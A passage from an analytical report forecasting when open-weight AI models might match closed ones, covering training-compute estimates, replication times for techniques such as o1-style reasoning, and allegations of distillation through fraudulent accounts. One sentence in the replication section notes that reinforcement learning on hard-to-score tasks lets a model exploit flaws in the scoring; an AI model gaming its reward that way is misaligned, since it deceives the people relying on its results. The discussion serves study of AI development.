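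If a developer doesn't publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, an analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI used both methods for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The estimate from parameters and tokens was 6.3e24 FLOP and the estimate from hardware was 9.8e24, so Epoch took the geometric mean, 7.9e24. Even with good disclosure, two sensible methods can differ by a factor of 1.6.

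Estimates are much rougher when developers disclose less. Epoch put the first Mistral Large at 1.1e25 FLOP, based on a report that training had cost under €20 million and on assumptions that chips rented for €1.90 an hour and ran at 30% of peak speed. Epoch labels that figure "Likely", which it defines in a note on another model as within a factor of ten either way.

### What the formula leaves out

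The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Next comes post-training, which increasingly means reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Estimates can miss this second stage, as the one for DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 9.7e24 FLOP. Epoch's figure is the same, so it apparently leaves out post-training. In that stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, largely by reinforcement learning, and then combined their skills in a single model.

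Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of K2's training text in different styles, because good human text is scarce and repeating it too often does harm. In a test on an early version of K2, ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on a set of factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the model that writes it, so generating a trillion tokens with a model of K2's size would add only 2% to K2's total compute. The estimate omits more if a stronger model writes the text, because it doesn't include the compute used to train that model.

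Failed runs and experiments probably matter most. *Kimi K2* describes a test model with 9 billion active parameters in which some internal values grew so large that they could have made training fail. Moonshot had to fix this before training K2, and the 3.0e24 FLOP figure excludes that work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that most of AI developers' compute goes into experiments, and that even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with modest budgets, use much more for experiments than for final runs. A developer's total compute budget would therefore be a better indicator than its largest run, but developers seldom publish it.

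### The largest runs so far

The figures below come from Epoch's May 2026 table. The last column gives each model's ECI score, and a dash means Epoch had not yet calculated one.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Confident | 129.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | July 2024 | 2.1e25 | Likely | 128.9 |
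| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | April 2025 | 7.1e24 | Confident | – |
| Kimi K2 | Open | July 2025 | 3.0e24 | Confident | 140.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | Likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | Likely | – |
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Likely | 126.0 |
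| Grok 3 | Closed | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | Likely | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | February 2025 | 3.8e26 | Likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | Speculative | 150.0 |

Epoch also labels some entries "Confident" that have no compute figure, including Kimi K2.6, so the label seems to describe the entry as a whole. The figure for K2.5 probably includes the compute used to train K2. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, clearly updated since) puts K2.5's own training at about 15 trillion tokens. Training on those plus K2's 15.5 trillion would take 5.9e24 FLOP, close to Epoch's figure.

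The largest open run in the table, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is also one of the oldest. It used almost four times as much compute as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did nearly two years later. A chart of the largest open run to date would have jumped in July 2024 and stayed flat since, while the scores of open-weight models rose by about 20 points. A forecaster who wants to see a trend should follow several large runs. Epoch AI does this when it compares Chinese models with those from the rest of the world, including only models that ranked in their group's top ten by compute at release.

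Kimi K3 came out after Epoch compiled the table. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave the total size (2.8 trillion parameters) and the number of experts in use (16 out of 896), but not the number of active parameters or training tokens. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, exactly the total multiplied by 16/896. That calculation leaves out the parts of the model that every token passes through. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 104 billion, more than twice as many.

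With 104 billion active parameters, K3 required 6.2e23 FLOP per trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used between 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, and 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, K3's pre-training took between 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP. That would probably make K3 the largest Chinese open training run, though Moonshot would have needed about 61 trillion tokens to match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate relies on a guess about the token count and should be updated with the real number.

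Training compute is harder to estimate for other 2026 models. Epoch gives no figure for Z.ai's GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, and the newer GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Mistral Large 4 all came out after the May table. To estimate compute for each of them, a forecaster needs only the number of active parameters and training tokens, and can't substitute the model's total size or leaderboard rank.

The best open-weight model can come from a run much smaller than the largest open one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two leading open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, but it probably took much less compute than V4 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists at most 16 billion active parameters and reports that the base model, before post-training, performs on a par with V4 Pro's on DeepSeek's internal tests. If DeepSeek again used about 32 trillion tokens, the run took roughly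 3e24 FLOP, about a third of V4 Pro's figure.

### Turning the ratio into time

Dividing one model's compute by another's gives a ratio, and an assumed growth rate turns the ratio into years:

years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

GPT-5's training compute of 6.6e25 FLOP is about 11 times Kimi K2.5's 5.8e24. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals 1.5 years of growth. xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as K2.5, a gap of 2.8 years. Fivefold may be slightly too high, since compute grew about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. At fourfold growth, the gaps are 1.8 and 3.2 years.

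To get the lag, we have to add the time between the release of GPT-5 and that of K2.5, almost six months, to these results. Starting from K2.5 in January 2026 and growing fivefold a year, open runs would reach GPT-5's compute in the summer of 2027, two years after GPT-5's release. We can also measure backwards, as in the ordinary time lag, from when a closed model first used more compute than K2.5, which requires no growth rate. GPT-4 had used more by its release in March 2023, even at the low end of Epoch's 90% interval for it, 8.2e24 FLOP. By this measure, K2.5 was almost three years behind at release. Cloutier and colleagues add that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, so the training run ended in the summer of 2022.

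The careful estimates of the lag in ability centre on about six months. Something has to account for the other year or two.

### Why open-weight models score so well on so little compute

Overestimates of closed models' compute may explain part of the discrepancy, since Epoch marks its figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. They probably don't explain all of it, because the error would have to be large. At fivefold annual growth, a six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 2.2, which would put GPT-5 at 1.3e25 FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's figure and less than its central estimate for GPT-4. That isn't impossible, but the somewhat firmer estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are even higher than Epoch's figure for GPT-5.

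Training compute predicts an individual model's score rather poorly, even among closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 came out in the same month, and Claude scored three points higher with about a tenth of the compute. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by twelve points with less than a fifth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 overtook Llama 3.1 405B within five months, although Llama had used over eleven times as much compute. A tenfold difference in compute between two models of similar ability is therefore not unusual. The comparison with Grok 4 deserves little weight because Epoch suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

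Open-weight developers have also become more efficient. In Moonshot's experiments for K2, models with more experts to choose from, but the same number active, needed less compute to reach a given error in predicting text. A model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute as one that used one in 48. Moonshot now claims a further 2.5-fold improvement from K2 to K3. SK Telecom, a Korean company, reports in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that it trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor, and that the new model still scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks.

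These are the developers' own claims, but the direction seems right. It is less clear why efficiency should help open-weight developers more than closed ones. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits China's open ecosystem with keeping its developers near the frontier despite a shortage of compute. Developers do borrow from one another. K2 uses an attention method from DeepSeek-V3, and V4 uses the Muon training algorithm, which Moonshot had already scaled up for K2. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same reports. Epoch makes this point and adds that some innovations save more at larger scale, which favours developers with more chips. Published efficiency gains can therefore explain why open-weight models improve quickly, but not obviously why their lag behind closed models is short.

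Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more one-sided, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch guesses that it reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence for this is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of several things its developers did. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The savings also vary greatly between benchmarks, so a narrow test can overstate the benefit of distillation.

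Post-training probably matters as much as pre-training. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 more training, including reinforcement learning. By Epoch's figures, this raised compute by only about 6%, from 3.3e24 to 3.5e24 FLOP, but raised the ECI score by almost seven points. K2 Thinking scored five points above K2 with 40% more compute. A modest amount of well-directed training can clearly produce gains that a much larger pre-training run does not. Closed developers can do the same and have more chips, so the advantage for open developers should shrink if reinforcement learning comes to need much more compute.

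Tuning models to public benchmarks may also explain some of the apparent success, but it can't by itself account for an elevenfold difference in compute. The longest lag found on private tests is ten months, which corresponds to a compute ratio of only 3.8 if compute grows fivefold a year.

Together, though, if the true lag is ten months and distillation saves a factor of three, these effects could account for a ratio of about 11, the whole difference in compute between K2.5 and GPT-5. Both inputs come from wide ranges, so the match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that open-weight developers needn't have a secret advantage in efficiency, and that their position may depend quite heavily on access to the outputs of closed models.

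### Chips, clusters and money

A training run takes months, and a developer has to secure the chips beforehand. News of a new cluster can therefore move a forecast before any model exists. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, has a top speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. Meta got roughly 40% of the top speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate one chip does about 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days, which allows a rough conversion:

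| Size of run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost at Mistral Large's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (3.0e24) | about 1,000 | about €5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7e24) | about 3,200 | about €17 million |
| GPT-5 (6.6e25) | about 21,000 | about €120 million |
| Grok 4 (5.0e26) | about 160,000 | about €890 million |

The companies may have used other chips or paid different sums. The last column applies the price and the 30% speed that Epoch assumed for Mistral Large in early 2024, and newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic would change both columns. Still, the table suggests that money for one final run is not the main obstacle, since a well-funded start-up could rent enough chips for a run of GPT-5's size.

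The harder part is paying for the experiments before a training run and for serving customers after it. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A new funding round is a sign of convergence only if it pays for much more than the next model. State-supported runs have so far been smaller. A.X K2, part of a South Korean national programme, has 33 billion active parameters and took about 1.7e24 FLOP to train, a little over half as much as Kimi K2.

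Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, also face American export controls, which restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. China's own chip production is still behind. Smuggling chips and renting them through foreign cloud companies help somewhat, but neither is reliable enough for a cluster that has to run for months. Epoch therefore thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the two to three years from April 2026. It could widen sooner, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may already be widening.

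A count of chips can overstate what a developer can do with them. Very large mixture-of-experts models spread their parameters across many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems that closely link 64 or more chips. A company with thousands of ordinary eight-chip servers may nominally have enough computing power and still struggle with such a model. Export rules or Chinese production plans for these linked systems therefore deserve more attention than total chip sales.

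Data could become a constraint too. Epoch AI found that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per active parameter, K2 on 475, and V4 Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4 Pro, on about 2,500. A model with few active parameters is cheap to run, but increasing its training compute then requires more text. A developer that runs short of good text must either activate more parameters, as Moonshot did with K3, or rely more on rewriting existing text and on reinforcement learning.

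If Meta or Google released its best model openly, most of the compute gap would vanish that day, regardless of export rules or Chinese chip production. Llama 3.1 405B holds the record for the largest open training run because Meta had the chips and chose to publish the weights. Google controls more AI computing power than anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and already releases smaller models openly under the name Gemma.

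### Readings that would change a forecast

The ratio has coexisted with a short lag for years, so its level shouldn't change a forecast much, though whether it is rising or falling might. Estimates of the recent growth in open runs depend on the starting model. From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as the closed frontier is thought to be growing. Between two flagships from the same company, DeepSeek-V3 and V4 Pro, it grew only 2.3-fold a year.

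If the training compute of the largest open-weight models grew fivefold a year from V4 Pro, it would reach GPT-5's 6.6e25 FLOP in about July 2027. An open-weight run of that size in 2026 or early 2027 would be good evidence of convergence, especially if the developer had also published efficiency gains. Large, confirmed cloud contracts for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai would be earlier signs of it, as would looser export rules for linked systems.

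Parity would be less likely if the leading open-weight developers were still training at 1e25 to 2e25 FLOP in mid-2027 while closed developers filled their new data centres. Tighter control over the outputs of closed models would reduce the chances further by limiting distillation, which seems to cut the compute needed several-fold. A single small release like V4.1 Flash shouldn't count as divergence, because a developer that gets the same ability from a third of the compute has made progress. Several such releases together with stagnant scores would be more worrying.

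The indicator's main weakness is that its data on closed models are out of date. Epoch's May table has no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any ratio calculated for Kimi K3 compares it with closed models from the summer of 2025. If closed runs have since grown fourfold, the true closed-to-open ratio is four times the calculated one.

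A closed model's size can be estimated from its answers, but the estimates can be far off, and size alone doesn't determine training compute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter counts from how many obscure facts a model knows. Some of its estimates for models of known size are good, such as 909 billion parameters for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion. But it put DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1.5 trillion, 5.4 times the actual 284 billion. Even an accurate estimate would give only the total parameter count, and calculating training compute requires the number of active parameters and training tokens. For closed models, company spending and data-centre capacity are currently better evidence, though they cover everything a company does with its chips.

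## Time taken to replicate new techniques

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train, but some of the biggest advances have come from new ways of training. Replication time is the time from the first public demonstration of a new technique in a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that achieves the same result. The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, which reasoned at length before answering and did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did much the same, on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

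A reliable replication time would let forecasters estimate, as soon as a closed model showed a new skill, when an open-weight model would have it too. But even for o1, the replication time ranges from one month to twelve, depending on which events mark the start and end.

### Starting and stopping the clock

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | First open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, by the end of 2024 | at most 3.6 months |
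| Same | DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Same | Updated R1 equals OpenAI's model on a set of benchmarks, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Same | DeepSeek publishes a fuller account of its method, 17 September 2025 | 12 months |
| OpenAI's version of o1 dated 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 1.1 months |

The first row includes any open-weight model that uses the technique, however well the model performs. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview qualifies, although R1 soon overshadowed it. The third row requires an open-weight model to match the closed model's score. Cloutier and colleagues combined several reasoning benchmarks into one score. R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model on it, and DeepSeek closed that gap four months later. A developer copying the technique may care more about the published method. R1's first paper described it in January, and a peer-reviewed version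 described it more fully in September.

The measured lag depends just as much on the starting date. In September 2024 OpenAI published scores for o1 but released only o1-preview, a weaker early version. DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version of o1, which came out only 34 days before R1. The lag can't be measured from the date the closed developer published its method, because OpenAI didn't publish one.

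For forecasting, it seems best to measure replication time from a technique's first public demonstration to the date an open-weight model equals the original's score on a named test. Both dates are then public, and nobody has to judge what counts as the same technique. The date of the first open attempt is also worth recording, because an attempt shows that other developers have understood the idea.

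### How DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that o1 had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more training and with more time spent on each answer. The announcement gave a few examples of the model's reasoning but no algorithm, training data or model size. OpenAI also chose to show users only a summary of each chain of thought, the working that the model writes before its answer, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but not how to implement it.

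Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a surprisingly simple method. They started with DeepSeek-V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the program gave each one a reward *r* for being correct and for following the required format. The algorithm then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

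*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at each step. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. The usual algorithm needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going, but comparing answers within a group makes it unnecessary.

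R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. However, its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model further on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

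R1 matched OpenAI's models on some tests but not others:

| Test | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

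The companies did not run every test in the same way, and DeepSeek took the December scores from OpenAI's reports, so small differences mean little. On contest mathematics, R1 clearly passed o1's September score. On GPQA it was still slightly below o1-preview, so under a strict equal-score rule, replication was not yet complete on that test. R1-Zero scored 75.8 on GPQA, so reinforcement learning alone had reached OpenAI's level, and the extra training stages seem to have lowered R1's score by a few points. The gap on SimpleQA probably has little to do with reasoning, since SimpleQA tests factual recall. An equal-score rule can therefore measure the quality of the base model as well as the technique.

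The final training took only a small part of the 130 days. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for roughly 80 more to train R1, less than two weeks in total. At $2 per chip-hour, the training and the preparation of training examples cost $294,000. That excludes the base model, which DeepSeek had released only in December, and the experiments, including earlier ones on a 30-billion-parameter model. A developer that already has a good base model and a working recipe could presumably repeat the final training in weeks.

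DeepSeek may not have worked out everything itself. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek did not add these deliberately. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method was probably good enough without such examples. The replications are fairly strong evidence that distillation wasn't necessary, but they can't show that DeepSeek didn't use it.

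### Other cases, including an unfinished one

Few other advances are as easy to date, because most new closed models combine many improvements. Apart from the o1 row, the table below gives the time taken to match a level of ability rather than to copy a single technique.

| Ability | First closed model | First open-weight match | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability of GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
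| General ability of GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | about 14 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability of GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | about 7 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Reasoning at the level of o1 | September 2024 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Coding and research agents at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
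| The same, at the level of GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Long attacks on simulated networks, at the level of Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Building software exploits at the level of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None in the July 2026 tests | over 3 months, unfinished | CAISI and UK AISI |

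Cloutier and colleagues divide these years into three eras and conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new one. The times, roughly 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, fit this pattern, but there are only three, and the first is doubtful. It treats Llama 3.1 405B as the first open-weight model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by Epoch AI's index, an earlier one had already caught up with the stronger GPT-4. The third time would be six months if it were measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests, instead of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had also been on general release since May 2025, so rivals had half a year to study the approach before Opus 4.5 came out.

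Some techniques need a more careful rule for deciding when they have been replicated. For long context, the ability to work with very long documents, the length a developer advertises shows how much text the model accepts, but not whether it can find and use a detail in the middle. Research agents, which search the web and write reports, combine a model with other software. Publishing all of that software shouldn't count as an open-weight replication if it still relies on a closed model.

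Techniques probably spread fastest where a program can easily check the answers. DeepSeek's method relied on such checks, and its researchers warned that reinforcement learning was harder to scale for tasks like writing, where the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. They had also used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay closest to closed ones in coding, where public code is plentiful and automatic checks are possible. Techniques for long, open-ended work should take longer to replicate, which would fit the lag of almost seven months in UK AISI's network tests.

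An average that omits the unfinished case in the last row would be biased, as with unfinished benchmark gaps, but a forecaster can correct for this. In a hypothetical set of six new techniques, open-weight models have replicated three, after 3, 5 and 7 months. The other three have been public for 4, 10 and 12 months and have no open equivalent yet. The finished cases average five months, but two of the unfinished ones have already taken at least twice as long.

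Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each replication, it counts only the techniques that have been public for at least that long and were still without an open equivalent:

- At 3 months, one of six is replicated, so 5/6 remain, or 83%.
- At 5 months, one of the four still under observation is replicated, and 83% × 3/4 leaves 62.5%.
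- At 7 months, one of the remaining three is replicated, and 62.5% × 2/3 leaves 42%.

The estimated median time to replicate a technique is seven months, and about 42% of techniques should take longer than that. The method assumes that new techniques are about as hard to replicate as old ones. This may be wrong, but leaving out techniques that haven't been replicated yet would require a much stronger assumption.

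### How techniques reach other developers

A new technique is most straightforward to replicate when its method is published. DeepSeek's researchers published the group-comparison algorithm in 2024, and after R1's release anyone, including closed developers, could use the whole method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025.

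Independent rediscovery takes longer, but a public demonstration makes it much easier. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has succeeded, others know that the effort is likely to pay off. In its best example, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, built something similar within seven months. The copy scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, so a rule requiring an equal score would not have counted it as a replication.

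Leaks are harder to trace because outsiders seldom learn which details researchers pass on when they talk to one another or change jobs. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The rumour is weak evidence, but two weeks is plausible given how quickly DeepSeek completed its final training. If true, it suggests that much of the delay before R1 was specific to DeepSeek, which had to finish a suitable base model and had fewer chips for experiments.

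Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that knew exactly how a new closed model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. This argument is strong for techniques that require a new base model but weaker for those that developers can add to an existing one, as DeepSeek did with reasoning.

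Unlike the other routes, distillation requires access to the closed model or at least to its outputs, so a developer can begin on the day the model is released but not before. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled o1 in 2024, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

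### What distillation can and can't copy

Epoch AI's essay describes distillation as the most plausible way for developers with little compute to stay close to the leaders. Distillation doesn't require much data. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 800,000 examples averaging roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about four billion tokens in total.

The volumes that closed developers allege are often larger. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by the researcher Nathan Lambert that Epoch AI uses, the amounts would be:

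| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

If these figures are right, MiniMax had enough material to considerably improve the later stages of its training. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the dataset it used to distil R1, but Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, where even a modest number of exchanges might be valuable. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Attempts to replicate some skills may therefore begin almost immediately after a model is released.

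But distillation has limits in large models as well as small ones. Epoch AI argues, following Lambert, that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well in many settings. Distillation can reduce that work, but the developer still has to build the practice tasks and run the reinforcement learning. On this view, distillation makes it easier to follow closed models closely than to overtake them.

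### Allegations, defences and replies

In addition to Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Google complained that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked, Fast Company Middle East reported. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

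SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint advisory on 8 September in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that the advisory dates DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, when the company was developing R1. This overlap makes it harder to tell how independently DeepSeek developed R1, but it doesn't establish that the company used the distilled outputs to build it.

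On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a central group to Moonshot, which had previously denied building its models through distillation. Anonymous sources later claimed that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this.

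Closed developers have responded by hiding more of their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities, watching for many accounts that send similar prompts, and sharing warning signs with one another. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. IBTimes UK reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic has an interest in reporting success, and the same report suggests that some distillers moved to OpenAI's models.

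*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called the US allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The point about distillation is fair, since Anthropic also describes it as widely used and legitimate, but the dispute is mainly about fraudulent accounts, terms of service and possible theft of intellectual property. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

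None of this measures how much slower Chinese or open-weight progress would be without distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. A large number of exchanges shows that a lab put effort into distillation, but not how much it benefited. The new defences may provide a rough test. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims, open-weight models should take longer to match skills that appear only in well-protected closed models. There is no clear sign of this yet. On one index, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier at release, which could mean that distillation matters less than claimed or that Moonshot had found another source.

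### Interpreting a change in replication times

Shorter replication times make parity more likely only if closed developers don't speed up as well. Cloutier and colleagues' figures allow a comparison between the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era and the average interval between leading closed releases:

| Era | Time to match | Interval between closed releases | Ratio |
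|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | about 510 days | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | 258 days | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents, from 2025 | 147 days | 51 days | 2.9 |

Open-weight developers now match closed models in far fewer days than they used to, but closed developers still release two or three models in the time it takes to match one. This count is a crude measure because many of those releases contain no important new technique, but it suggests that faster replication has mostly kept pace with faster closed releases. A fall to one release or fewer would be much better evidence for parity than another halving of the replication time.

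Longer replication times would be evidence against parity, especially if they affected several techniques and several open-weight developers. Replication could take longer because of better defences against distillation, or because new techniques need more compute or slower experiments. A single long delay is weaker evidence, since the developer may be waiting for its next base model.

Secrecy can make replication look faster than it is. Suppose a closed developer discovers a technique in January, uses it privately and releases it in July, and an open-weight developer matches it in August. The measured replication time is one month, although the closed developer had the technique seven months earlier. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that if Anthropic's Mythos had finished training in mid-February, the company would have held it for 114 days before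 releasing Fable 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, scored higher than Fable 5 on their benchmarks, though they still preferred Fable for their own work. Moonshot took less than two months counting from Fable's release, but about five counting from the assumed end of Mythos's training.

If closed developers start keeping new models private for longer, measured replication times could fall while their real lead grows. Before treating a sudden fall as progress by open-weight models, a forecaster should therefore check whether the closed developer delayed its release. System cards, interviews and later papers sometimes reveal when training finished, but often only months afterwards.

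## How often open models are released, and what is held back

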